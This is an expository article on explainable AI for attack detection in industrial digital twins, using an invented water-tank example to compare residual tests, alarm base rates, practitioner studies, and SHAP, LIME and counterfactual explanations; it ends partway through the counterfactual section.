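# Explainability and transparency of AI in security-critical digital twins: how automation, intelligence and trust trade off

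## Digital twins, attack detection and the three aims

A digital twin is a computer model of a physical system that exchanges data with that system automatically, in both directions. In a water plant, for instance, sensor readings keep the model up to date, and the model's results go back to the plant as advice, corrections or control commands. *Advancing Security with Digital Twins* (Airehenbuwa, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to NASA's Apollo programme in the 1960s, when engineers kept a second spacecraft on Earth, reproduced the flight conditions in it as closely as the data allowed, and used it to work out how to help a crew in trouble. Michael Grieves proposed a digital counterpart in a talk at the University of Michigan in 2002, and John Vickers of NASA later came up with the name.

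Engineers mostly use digital twins to plan maintenance and tune production. In an industrial control system, meaning the sensors, controllers and actuators that run a physical process, the same predictions can reveal an intruder, because a reading or command that does not fit the physics of the plant is suspicious. A program called the detector checks for such mismatches and raises an alarm, and then a person or another program has to respond while the process keeps running. A wrong response can flood a building or spoil a water supply, so it matters how much of the work machines do alone, how often they are right and how far people are willing to rely on them.

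### Model, shadow and twin

Some systems called digital twins are not twins in this sense. The usual classification comes from *Digital Twin in manufacturing* (Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues, 2018), which reviewed the manufacturing literature and sorted it by how integrated each digital copy is with its original. In a digital model, no data flow automatically, so a person enters the updates and carries any results back to the plant. In a digital shadow, data flow automatically only from the plant to the model. In a digital twin, data flow automatically in both directions, so a change in the copy also changes the original. *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) illustrates the first two with a car, where the design drawing is a model and the dashboard display of speed and mileage is a shadow.

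Kritzinger and colleagues found fewer publications about full twins than about models and shadows, and the term "digital twin" is still used more loosely than the definition allows. *Security and Trust Considerations for Digital Twin Technology* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, counts any electronic representation of a real-world entity as a digital twin, which would cover models, shadows and full twins. *Technical Paper on Cybersecurity scenarios and Digital Twins* (2023), from the European Cyber Security Organisation (ECSO), states that no unified definition exists. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026) calls it highly unlikely, for security reasons, that a twin could control the computing system in question. It describes a shadow instead, but still uses the word "twin".

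Much of the vagueness concerns the return path. It can carry recommendations, corrections or control, according to *Trans-Domain Digital Twin* (2026). *Security-Enhancing Digital Twins* (Eckhart, Ekelhart and colleagues, 2023) grades this feedback by how much a person still does. With manual feedback, such as an intrusion alert, people read the results and act on them. With cooperative feedback, the twin proposes a change, possibly after testing it in simulation, and a person approves it. With autonomous feedback, the twin needs no approval. On the strict definition, then, a system that only alerts its users is a digital shadow, not a digital twin.

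*Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid* (2026) describes twins that could operate the physical system but whose human supervisors do not let them. *BALLAST* (2026), a proposal for defending control networks, reports that twins in security work are usually passive or diagnostic, but it names a few that act, including one that chooses a countermeasure by predicting the effects of each option. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) envisage more autonomy in *Digital Twin AI*. Their four stages run from modelling a system, through mirroring it and intervening in it, to managing it autonomously, and they count explainability and trustworthiness among the open problems.

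A missing return path from model to plant matters little for detection, because a detector needs only the data flowing from plant to model. Findings about a detector on a digital shadow should therefore hold for the same detector on a digital twin. The return path does matter for the response, because once it is automatic, a false alarm can close a valve.

### From a prediction to an alarm

In *Explainable AI for cybersecurity automation, intelligence and trustworthiness in digital twin*, Sarker, Janicke and colleagues (2024) distinguish using a twin to protect a plant ("DT for cybersecurity") from protecting the twin itself ("Cybersecurity for DT"). The two are connected because an attacker who corrupts the twin also corrupts whatever protection it gives the plant.

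Eckhart and colleagues write that a plant's defenders can use a twin to rehearse attacks, test patches, train staff and reconstruct incidents, or as a decoy for intruders. Testing and training may require disconnecting the twin from the plant to avoid disturbing the real process, and a decoy should have no path back to the plant at all. Intrusion detection, however, needs a twin that follows the plant in real time.

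*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) describes the basic procedure for detecting attacks by checking plant data against physics. It surveys detectors that work this way and tests several on a room-sized water-treatment testbed.

1. From earlier readings and the commands to the pumps and valves, the detector computes what a sensor should show next. Call this prediction ŷ.
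2. The actual reading, y, arrives.
3. The detector takes the difference, r = y − ŷ. This gap is the residual.
4. It compares the size of the residual, |r|, with a limit, τ.
5. If |r| reaches τ, it raises an alarm.

The prediction can come from physics equations, a model fitted to past data, or a mixture of the two. Airehenbuwa and colleagues note that the equations may be unobtainable for a complex system, in which case engineers use data instead. AI often enters the procedure here, as the model fitted to that data.

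Judging each reading by itself misses small deviations that persist. A cumulative test adds them up. The common version, CUSUM, keeps a running score S that starts at zero and changes with every reading:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + |r| − δ)

The constant δ allows for ordinary noise and is large enough that the score does not keep growing while the plant runs normally. The test raises an alarm when S passes the limit, then resets S to zero. Urbina and colleagues compared the two tests on the part of their testbed that doses water with acid to control its pH, setting both to a false-alarm probability of 0.01. When they faked a high pH reading, so that the acid pump kept running, both tests raised an alarm, but when they made the pump ignore its "off" commands and report that it was off, only the cumulative test did.

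Sensor noise and model errors keep the residual away from zero even without an attack, so designers set the limit to produce a particular rate of false alarms, as *Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security* (2020) describes. According to *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), a small limit can bring frequent false alarms, and a large one can let attacks pass. A more accurate twin eases this problem, but adding detail may not. Eckhart and colleagues point out that a coarser model can be more robust and lose synchronization with the plant less often.

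Engineers developed residual tests to find faults, and *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) argues that it is reasonable to reuse them to detect attacks on sensors. A manipulated sensor and a broken one can both pull the reading away from the estimate, and the test raises the same alarm in either case.

### A tank that may be about to overflow

The following example is invented. A tank with vertical walls and a floor of 10 square metres receives 0.05 cubic metres of water a second and releases 0.03, going by its flow readings. The twin predicts the level from a mass balance, the same equation that Urbina and colleagues use for a tank on their testbed: floor area times the rate at which the level changes equals inflow minus outflow. With these numbers,

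(0.05 − 0.03) / 10 = 0.002 metres a second,

or 0.12 m a minute. The level sensor reports a rise of only 0.02 m a minute. The gap therefore widens by 0.10 m a minute, and since the detector's limit is 0.20 m, the alarm comes after 2 minutes. The water started at 2.0 m, so at that moment the twin predicts 2.24 m and the sensor reports 2.04 m. The rim is at 3.2 m. If the flow readings are true and no water escapes on the way, the tank overflows 10 minutes after the start, which leaves 8 minutes from the alarm.

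The 2-minute detection time depends on the twin starting from the measured 2.0 m and then computing the level from the flows alone. If it instead reset itself to the sensor's reading every minute, the residual would be 0.10 m each time and would never reach 0.20 m, however high the water stood. A cumulative test would still catch the discrepancy. With an allowance of 0.02 m subtracted each minute, its score would rise from 0.08 to 0.16 to 0.24, passing the limit in the third minute.

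At least four causes would produce this alarm:

- Someone has falsified the level reading. The water really is rising by 0.12 m a minute.
- The inflow meter is wrong. Only about 0.033 cubic metres a second is coming in, and the level sensor is right.
- The tank has a leak. About one cubic metre a minute is escaping, and every instrument is right.
- The twin contains a wrong parameter, such as the factor that converts the inflow meter's signal into cubic metres. A factor half as large again as the true one would be enough, with nothing amiss in the plant.

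Only the falsified reading puts the tank on course to overflow at minute 10. In the other cases the reported level is correct, and the water, rising at 0.02 m a minute, would take an hour to reach the rim.

Such a falsification works on real equipment. Urbina and colleagues sent their tank's controller a false water level that rose more slowly than the real one, so that the controller would close the inlet too late. The controller acted at a reported 0.8 m and the tank overflowed at 1.1 m, so the attack had to hide a gap of 0.3 m. Of the three rates of increase they show, two reached that gap and one spilled water.

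Ma, Dang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Identifiability-Aware, Cost-Aware Triage of Physical Faults and Measurement-Integrity Anomalies* that an alarm shows that readings are abnormal but not why. The right response depends on the cause. A gearbox bearing that is really heating up needs maintenance, whereas a forged temperature calls for isolating the data channel and starting an incident response. As a check, they built pairs of sensor faults and attacks with identical readings, and their method could tell them apart no better than chance. In such cases, more readings of the same sort would not help, and someone has to get other evidence, such as a maintenance record or a look into the tank.

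### Three aims, and what counts as a trade-off

A plant's owner wants automation, intelligence and trust from the system that handles such an alarm. Automation is the share of the work, from sensing to acting, done without a person. Intelligence is the ability to turn data into correct detections, diagnoses and recommendations. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the system. It may not match the system's trustworthiness, which is the set of properties that would justify relying on it. Sarker and colleagues use trustworthiness as the third aim instead of trust, and abbreviate the three aims as "CyberAIT".

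Evidence can bear on whether two aims trade off only if the term means more than that both aims matter, which is how people tend to use it. One design dominates another if it does at least as well on every aim and better on at least one. The best available designs are those that no other available design dominates. Two aims trade off if, among these best designs, having more of one means having less of the other when the third aim stays level.

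Three designs for the tank, again with invented figures, show how this works. The proxy for intelligence is event recall, the share of real attacks during which the detector raised at least one alarm.

| Design | Work done without a person | Event recall | Alarms on which operators rely |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40% | 70% | 50% |
| Q | 60% | 90% | 80% |
| R | 90% | 90% | 60% |

Q beats P on every aim, so replacing P with Q involves no trade-off. Q and R detect attacks equally well, but R does more of the work on its own and operators rely on it less. If no better design is available, automation and trust trade off at that level of detection. A new design that matched R's automation and Q's trust at the same level of detection would remove the trade-off, so any claim of a trade-off applies only to the designs that exist so far.

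Automation and trust can also increase together. *Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid* argues that a shift to fully automated twins depends on people trusting them more. Where that is true, raising trust allows more automation.

Urbina and colleagues compare detectors similarly, but with two narrower aims. They plot the expected time between false alarms against the harm an attacker can do undetected. For any one detector, reducing false alarms increases that possible harm, but switching detectors can remove this trade-off. On the tank, the single-reading test prevented an overflow only with a limit so small that false alarms became numerous, while the cumulative test could prevent it with one false alarm expected every 170 minutes. Most of the earlier work they surveyed had used single-reading tests, so a reader of that literature would have overestimated how much more harm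 an attacker could do if false alarms were reduced.

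## Why an alarm needs a reason

When the alarm goes off in the invented tank example, the operator has at least four possible causes to consider and 8 minutes before the water may spill. The argument for attaching an explanation to such an alarm has four premises:

1. The right response depends on the cause.
2. In a running plant, a wrong response is costly.
3. The alarm alone does not reveal the cause.
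4. An explanation helps people find the cause in time.

The argument depends on all four. A household smoke alarm gives no reason and nobody minds, because people should leave the house whatever set it off, and leaving because of burnt toast is only a minor inconvenience.

### If the operator closes the inlet

Closing the inlet valve is the obvious way to stop a tank from overflowing. The table compares it with doing nothing, assuming that customers keep drawing 0.03 cubic metres a second and that any leak continues at the same rate. Times are counted from the alarm.

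| Cause | True level at the alarm | Operator closes the inlet | Operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged level reading | 2.24 m | No overflow; tank empty after 12 minutes unless the operator reopens the inlet | Overflow after 8 minutes |
| Faulty inflow meter | 2.04 m | Tank empty after 11 minutes | Water reaches the rim after 58 minutes |
| Leak | 2.04 m | Tank empty after 7 minutes | Water reaches the rim after 58 minutes |
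| Wrong parameter in the twin | 2.04 m | Tank empty after 11 minutes | Water reaches the rim after 58 minutes |

Closing the inlet prevents an overflow if someone has forged the level reading. In the other cases it interrupts the supply needlessly, and does so soonest if the tank is leaking. The right response therefore depends on the cause, at least if the only options are to close the inlet or leave it open.

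As a milder response, the operator could throttle the inlet until the inflow figure drops to 0.03 cubic metres a second, the same as the outflow. If the level reading is forged, the water then stays at 2.24 m. If there is a leak, the tank runs dry in about 20 minutes. If a meter is faulty or a parameter is wrong, the true inflow is only 0.02 cubic metres a second, and the tank runs dry in 34 minutes. The operator can therefore act usefully before knowing the cause, but still has to find it before the tank runs dry.

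Mistakes can be dangerous because control systems act on physical equipment that can harm people, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* points out. Chemical Engineering Progress' *Plug Holes in Swiss Cheese Model* (2017) describes a study of 11 incidents in which vessels overflowed. Most of the failures were in noticing the problem or working out its cause, and operators who misjudged the cause took the wrong action. It was much less common for operators to know what to do but make an error doing it, such as turning the wrong valve. Eleven incidents is a small sample, but the tank alarm could lead operators to misjudge the cause too.

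Failing to act on an alarm can also do harm. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) recall in *99% False Positives* that the US retailer Target had a tool that detected the malware behind its 2013 data breach. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off, and nobody acted on the alarm when it reached headquarters. Most security operations centres, the offices where analysts investigate alarms, avoid automatic decisions that might disrupt the business because their tools raise so many false alarms.

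The tank alarm supports the third premise, since any of the four causes produces it. Britain's safety regulator, the HSE, says in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response. An ordinary high-level alarm can meet that standard because it stands for one condition, and engineers can write down the response in advance. An anomaly alarm stands for any departure from what the twin predicted, so there is no single response to write down. Learned detectors that monitor a whole plant can give operators even less information than the tank alarm, which at least shows them which tank to check. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, note that such detectors do not identify which sensor or actuator an attacker manipulated.

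The flow and level readings cannot show which of the four causes triggered the alarm, but an explanation could still save time by pointing to a check that can. A second level gauge would expose a forged reading, and a walk around the tank might find a leak. The explanation must point to the right cause, though, because attributing the alarm to the meter when the level reading is false could cause a flood.

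### How often an alarm is real

The operator also has to consider that nothing is wrong at all. Suppose a detector makes one decision a minute and has a false-positive rate of 0.5%, meaning that it raises an alarm in one of every 200 minutes in which nothing is wrong. That gives

1,440 × 0.005 ≈ 7 false alarms a day, and

525,600 × 0.005 = 2,628 a year.

If the plant suffers one real attack a year and the detector raises one alarm for it, the chance that any given alarm is real is

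1 / (1 + 2,628) ≈ 0.04%.

An operator who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 99.96% of the time but would miss the only attack. Investigating the false alarms at ten minutes each would take 438 hours a year. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 525,600 for half of the alarms to be real.

The calculation somewhat exaggerates the workload because it counts every minute separately, whereas noise tends to persist, so false alarms come in runs. If an average run contained ten alarms and the operator treated each run as one incident, there would be about 263 false incidents a year, and 0.4% of all incidents would be real. The assumed rate is not extreme. When Urbina and colleagues set their cumulative test to one expected false alarm every 170 minutes, that came to more than 8 a day.

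Analysts in ordinary security centres report better but still poor odds that an alert is real. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, one analyst said one in every 100 alerts investigated was an actual threat, and another said 50 in every 200. The "99%" in the paper's title is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of false positives, most of which the researchers attribute to what analysts call benign triggers. A benign trigger occurs when the condition the tool looks for is present but has a legitimate reason. One customer of a security centre sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use. In a water plant, a crew draining a tank for cleaning could also set off an alarm. Even a detector that recognised the condition perfectly would raise these alarms, and the analyst needs to know the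 circumstances to dismiss them.

### What practitioners say they need

For *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) held semi-structured interviews with 18 practitioners who work on protecting these systems. They found that practitioners often struggle with tasks beyond detection, such as diagnosing an alarm. They also found barriers to using AI at all, including limited data collection and low trust in vendors' technology. Fung, Zeng and Bauer recommend interactive pilot projects in which practitioners can see how a model works.

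Other studies deal with security operations centres, which mostly monitor computer networks. In *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 professionals and interviewed 24 analysts. Participants said they would accept less accurate outputs if the explanation seemed relevant and came with evidence. If they did so in practice, a designer could gain their trust even as the detector got worse, which should worry a plant's owner. But these are stated preferences, and they don't show whether explanations lead to better decisions.

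In earlier interviews, Alahmadi and colleagues spoke to 21 staff in seven centres, most of them in the UK. One incident responder said he could not have much respect for a tool that did not show why it had raised an alarm. A lead analyst said a vague description left him unsure whether anything bad had happened, and the researchers report that such uncertainty leads to inaction. Analysts had more respect for alarms from rules they had written themselves for the network being monitored.

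Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners for *Everybody’s Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* and showed them sample explanations, such as a list of the features that mattered most or a confidence score. Ten wanted explanations to check whether the model was correct, and nine wanted them to understand the security event. The tank operator mainly needs to understand the event, but according to the researchers, most recent work on explanation methods is aimed at checking models. Some participants also worried that a wrong explanation might persuade an analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false positive.

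All of these studies asked people for their views. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested whether analysts could judge alarms correctly and explain their decisions. Twelve analysts at one security operations centre, which monitors both office networks and industrial controllers, had 30 minutes to mark six cases built from real past alarms as true or false and write down why. Of the 72 decisions, 60 were correct, but only 22 of those 60 came with a correct reason. In one case, where a firewall rule for software developers had triggered the alarms, 11 analysts gave the right verdict but only one knew why.

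The analysts were usually right without reasons, which seems to count against the need for them. But the analysts only had to choose between true and false, while an operator at the tank would also have to decide what to do with the inlet. The study also bears on the fourth premise. Many participants complained of missing information, although nearly all of what they wanted was in the logs or in the centre's database of equipment. They had about five minutes per case and apparently lacked a way to find the relevant facts in that time. A good explanation might help them do so, but the study did not test any tool that produced explanations.

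### Stuxnet and Oldsmar

Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, attacked the controllers of uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. One version interfered with the gas pressure in the centrifuges, and a later one changed the speed of their rotors. Ralph Langner, a control-system specialist who analysed the code, found that the pressure attack first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and then replayed them in a loop, so operators in the control room saw a plant running normally. Staff who found broken centrifuges could reasonably have blamed faulty parts.

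A twin that received only the replayed readings could not have shown the cause either, nor could any explanation based on them. Finding it would have required evidence that the attackers did not control, such as an independent measurement at the machines.

Attackers still put false data in front of operators. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that a group US agencies believe is affiliated with Iran has attacked controllers in water systems, energy and government facilities since at least March 2026. The group connects to exposed controllers with the vendor's own configuration software, so it doesn't need a software flaw. Investigators found manipulated data on operators' displays.

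In the Oldsmar case, the screen correctly showed what had changed, but the cause was unclear. In February 2021 an operator at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical, jump from 100 to 11,100 parts per million, and he immediately changed it back. The county sheriff announced that an intruder had got in through remote-access software, and news media around the world reported an attempt to poison a town's water. In 2023 the former city manager, Al Braithwaite, called the episode a non-event and said an employee had probably made the change by mistake. The FBI said it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion, which does not rule one out.

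The operator had to return the setting to 100 whoever had changed it, but for the analysts who dealt with the aftermath, the right response depended on the cause. An intruder would call for shutting off remote access, preserving the logs and warning other plants, while an employee's slip would call for making the software refuse absurd values. The first premise therefore held for the analysts but not for the operator.

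### Whether accuracy alone would do

A sceptic might accept that operators like explanations but argue that the money would be better spent on accuracy. People take medicines that have done well in trials without knowing how they work, and operators could likewise act on alarms from a detector with a good enough record. Mink and colleagues' interviews with practitioners give this view some support. Researchers tend to blame the slow adoption of machine learning in security on poor usability, including the lack of explanations, but most interviewees still saw effectiveness as a key obstacle, especially false positives. The false-alarm arithmetic also supports the sceptic's view, since fewer false alarms would leave fewer to explain.

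A detector's record covers only past attacks, and the next attack may be of a different kind. In *A False Sense of Security?*, Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) examined learned detectors for industrial systems, where published detection rates exceed 99%. The usual evaluation splits one dataset at random, so the same types of attack appear in both the training and test data. Kus and colleagues instead left a type of attack out of the training data and then tested the detectors on it. For some types, the detection rate fell to between 3.2% and 14.7%.

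That result applies to detectors trained on examples of attacks. Some detectors learn only from normal operation, but Kus and colleagues note that these generally detect fewer attacks and raise more false alarms. A residual test doesn't need such examples either, but its detection record can be misleading in the same way. For instance, Urbina and colleagues' single-reading test caught one of their two attacks on the pH control and missed the other.

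This weakens the case for relying on a record, but it does less to support explanations, because a missed attack raises no alarm to explain. Explanations can still help if engineers use them to inspect a detector before the next attack. One developer told Mink and colleagues that an expert in the field could look at what a model had learned and point out that it should be using other features. For example, if a detector's alarms all depended on the one network address that the attacker used in the training data, engineers could predict that it would miss an attack from any other address.

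Even if a detector raised an alarm during every attack and at no other time, the operator could not tell from the alarm alone what to do about the tank. An attacker could forge the level reading to hide rising water, or forge the inflow reading while the level reading stayed accurate. Both forgeries could produce the same residual and correctly trigger the alarm, but the operator should close the inlet in the first case and leave it open in the second.

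## Explanation: what each kind says about a detection

The tank operator needs to know what is happening in the plant, but most explanation methods describe how the detector got from the readings to the alarm. In *Explainable correlation-based anomaly detection for Industrial Control Systems*, Birihanu and Lendák (2025) note that such explanations describe causal effects in the model, not in the domain. Even so, they use one of these methods, SHAP, to look for the "root causes" of anomalies in industrial data, and a root cause is a fact about the plant. The slip is easy to make because explanations of the detector's calculation name real sensors and valves.

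### Interpretable detectors and post-hoc explanations

The residual test on the tank is an interpretable model, meaning that a person can follow its decision steps. An operator could redo the calculation on paper, so nobody needs a second program to explain the alarm. A small decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, has the same advantage. Rule-based classifiers do too, according to the review *AI-driven cybersecurity for industrial internet of things*.

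A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method that runs after the detector has decided. Engineers can attach one to almost any detector, including a neural network that nobody could follow step by step. However, it adds the risk that the explanation may misdescribe the detector, which may itself misjudge the plant. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the detector computed. An interpretable model removes the risk of an unfaithful explanation, but it can still misjudge the plant. If an engineer had entered the wrong floor area for the tank, the operator could follow every step of the calculation and still arrive at a false alarm.

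A twin can also mix the two. If a neural network predicts the water level and a fixed limit triggers the alarm, the operator can see that the predicted level crossed the limit, but not how the network arrived at that prediction.

The literature does not consistently separate interpretable models from black boxes. *Enhancing cybersecurity with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Almufarreh, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes random forests as "white-box" models in one passage and black boxes in another. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, and the one in this paper had 100 trees, each up to 20 questions deep. A person could trace one tree but would struggle to trace the vote of all 100, so interpretability depends on a model's size as well as its type. Published definitions don't always clarify the terms. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity*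 (Rjoub, Bentahar and colleagues, 2023) barely distinguishes explainability, defined as the degree to which a system can explain its decisions, from interpretability, defined as the degree to which it can provide insight into its decision-making.

### One alarm or the whole detector

A local explanation covers one decision, or a few, while a global explanation covers all the decisions a detector makes. An engineer deciding whether to install the tank's detector needs the global explanation, which is that the alarm goes off when the level predicted from the flows and the reported level differ by 0.20 m or more. An operator with 8 minutes left needs the local explanation, which gives the readings that produced this particular gap.

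Engineers often build a global explanation of a learned detector by averaging local ones, but the average can be a poor guide to a single case. *TwinExplainer* (Neupane, Mittal and colleagues, 2023) applied SHAP to a digital twin of military vehicles that followed 15 sensor channels from the engine, transmission, fuel system and brakes. On average across the dataset, vehicle speed, transmission oil temperature and engine coolant temperature contributed most. The paper also shows two individual predictions, one normal and one abnormal. In both, the speed of the transmission's output shaft made the largest upward contribution, although it was not among the top three channels overall.

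### One alarm explained four ways

Suppose the operator has changed nothing in the first five minutes of the tank example. The twin predicts that the water has risen by 0.60 m, but the sensor reports a rise of 0.10 m, and the gap of 0.50 m is well over the limit. Four kinds of explanation could present this alarm as follows.

| Kind | Question it answers | What the operator might read |
|---|---|---|
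| Broken rule | Which expected relation failed? | Inflow minus outflow does not match the rise in level; the gap is 0.50 m |
| Attribution | Which inputs raised the score above that of a reference case? | Inflow 0.50 m, outflow 0, level reading 0 |
| Counterfactual | What is the smallest change that would have silenced the alarm? | An inflow reading just under 0.04 cubic metres a second |
| Generated text | What does the alarm mean, in words? | The level sensor is probably drifting and needs recalibrating |

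Under the rule, any instrument in the balance could be at fault. The attribution and the counterfactual point to the inflow meter, and the text gives the level sensor as the cause. The same readings could produce all four explanations.

### The broken rule

Engineers write down a relation that should always hold, and the detector checks each set of readings against it. A failed check produces both the alarm and its explanation. For the tank, the relation is the mass balance. If that check fails, the cause could be any of the four already listed or a faulty outflow meter, and the check does not rank them.

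When two rules use the same instrument, comparing them can shorten the list of possible causes. Suppose a second tank, with a floor of 20 square metres, feeds the first through the same inflow meter and has no other inlet or outlet. If the meter reads 0.05 cubic metres a second, the second tank's level should fall by 0.15 m a minute. If its level sensor reports that fall, the inflow meter and its conversion factor are probably right, and the operator can concentrate on the first tank's level reading, its outflow meter and a possible leak. If the level falls by only 0.10 m a minute, the real flow is about 0.033 cubic metres a second and the inflow figure is wrong. The check fails if an attacker can forge both tanks' level readings.

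*ANSR-DT* (2025) proposes a twin that generates logical rules in Prolog, a logic programming language, while it operates. It argues that post-hoc attribution yields statistics about a model but no rule that a person could audit. The rules also shape how the system controls the process, so the explanation and the action share the same source. This helps make the explanation faithful, but a wrong rule would lead to both a wrong explanation and a wrong action.

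### Attribution with SHAP

An attribution gives each input a share of the alarm score. SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, calculates the shares with a formula from cooperative game theory, which deals with how players who have earned something together should divide it. In SHAP the inputs are the players and the detector's output is what they divide. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

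where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have their observed values and all the others have baseline values, which stand for a normal state. The second bracket is therefore the change in the score when input i switches from its baseline to its observed value. The first bracket weights that change by how often the set S would have switched before i if the inputs switched one at a time in random order.

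For the tank after 5 minutes, the score is

|30 × (inflow − outflow) − reported rise|.

The factor 30 comes from 300 seconds divided by 10 square metres of floor. Take as the baseline a tank in balance, with an inflow of 0.03, an outflow of 0.03 and no rise. The observed values are 0.05, 0.03 and 0.10. Outflow is the same in both cases, so switching it never changes the score and its share is zero. The other two inputs give four combinations:

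| Inputs at their observed values | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Inflow only | 0.60 m |
| Reported rise only | 0.10 m |
| Both | 0.50 m |

If the inflow switches first, it raises the score from 0 to 0.60 m, and the reported rise then lowers it to 0.50 m. If the reported rise switches first, it raises the score to 0.10 m, and the inflow adds the remaining 0.40 m. Averaging over the two orders gives

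inflow: (0.60 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.50 m

reported rise: (−0.10 + 0.10) / 2 = 0 m.

The shares add up to 0.50 m, the difference between the observed score and the baseline score, as Shapley shares always do.

Now suppose that an attacker has forged the level reading but left every other instrument alone. The water really has risen by 0.60 m, and the inflow meter is accurate. SHAP attributes the detection entirely to the inflow meter and not at all to the level sensor, because its inputs are the same whatever the cause. An operator who concluded that the inflow meter was faulty would leave the inlet open, and the tank would overflow 5 minutes later.

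The calculation is correct. Attribution identifies the input that moved the score away from its baseline, which may not be the input that the attacker tampered with. Here the attacker wanted the level to look normal, so the forged reading stayed close to its usual value while the genuine inflow reading moved. In a cruder attack that made the forged reading jump, that reading would receive more of the attribution. Experiments on known attacks, such as those by Fung, Zeng and Bauer, can measure how often attributions identify the manipulated component.

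### How the baseline changes the answer

The balanced tank is only one possible baseline. Here are the shares for three baselines, all of them normal states with a score of zero:

| Baseline | Inflow | Outflow | Rise in 5 minutes | Input that receives the whole 0.50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, low demand | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 | Inflow |
| Balanced, high demand | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | Outflow |
| Filling normally | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.60 m | Reported rise |

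Each baseline points to a different instrument as the source of the problem. Someone who knew about the forgery might prefer the filling-tank baseline because it points to the level sensor. But it would point there just as strongly if the level reading were correct and the inflow meter were broken.

Attributions averaged over many baselines still depend on which baselines are chosen. If half the reference cases were balanced tanks at low demand and half were tanks filling normally, inflow and the reported rise would receive 0.25 m each, and a different mix would change the proportions. Neupane and colleagues measured contributions from the average prediction over the training data, so their attributions depended partly on how the vehicles had been driven. An engineer who shows attributions to operators should therefore also tell them what baseline was used.

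Another difficulty is that the calculation requires scores for some partly switched inputs that never occur in an intact tank with working instruments. For example, with the inflow at its observed value and the level at its baseline, more water enters the tank than leaves it, yet the level does not change. This problem arises wherever inputs depend on one another, as most do in a physical process. Almufarreh and colleagues cite earlier findings that SHAP values can become less stable when features are highly correlated.

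SHAP is also slow because the number of input combinations doubles with each added input. Three inputs have 8 combinations, the 15 vehicle channels have 32,768, and the 49 features in the network dataset that Almufarreh and colleagues used have about 563 trillion. Software therefore estimates the shares from a sample of combinations or exploits the structure of a particular model. *Multi-Agent System-driven Digital Twins for predictive maintenance* (2026) describes SHAP as hard to run in real time on embedded systems, the small computers inside industrial equipment. The faster variants may help, but according to that review, researchers still have to test how accurate their explanations are and how they affect operators' confidence.

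### Attribution with LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, replaces the detector with a simple formula that behaves similarly near the alarm in question. It works in four steps:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the observed readings.
2. Run the detector on each copy and record the score.
3. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a linear formula to the weighted results and read off its coefficients.

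LIME fits a linear formula g that makes Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² small, where z runs over the copies, f is the detector's score, and π weights each copy by its closeness to the original input.

The tank's detector is already linear near the observed readings, so LIME would recover its formula exactly: 30 × inflow − 30 × outflow − reported rise. The coefficient of the reported rise is −1, so a reading 0.10 m higher would lower the score by 0.10 m. SHAP gave the same input a share of zero. Both results are correct, because LIME describes how the score would respond to a small change in the observed readings, while SHAP divides the difference between the current score and the baseline score among the inputs. The LIME coefficients do not show which reading is false either.

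The copies have to stay close to the original. If the reported rise exceeded the predicted rise in some of them, the score would increase with the reading instead of falling, and the fitted line would mix the two patterns. In a complicated detector, the score can change direction like this anywhere. According to *AI-driven cybersecurity for industrial internet of things*, LIME is usually faster than SHAP but less consistent between runs, because it relies on random changes to the data. An analyst who runs it twice on the same alarm could therefore get two different rankings.

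### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the inputs that would have silenced the alarm, preferably the smallest. A program can search for one by altering the readings and running the detector again until the score falls below the limit. For the tank, arithmetic is enough. Changing one reading at a time, the alarm would stop with any of these values:

- an inflow just under 0.04 cubic metres a second instead of 0.05
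- an outflow just over 0.04 cubic metres a second instead of 0.03
- a reported rise just over 0.40 m instead of 0.10 m

Which change is smallest depends on how the designer compares metres with cubic metres a second. As a percentage of the reading, the inflow changes least, by 20%, against 33% for the outflow and 300% for the rise. The designer could instead divide each change by the range of the instrument. If the flow meters go up to 0.10 cubic metres a second and the level gauge covers the full 3.2 m of the tank, the flow changes are 10% of the range and the level change is about 9%, so the level reading becomes the explanation.

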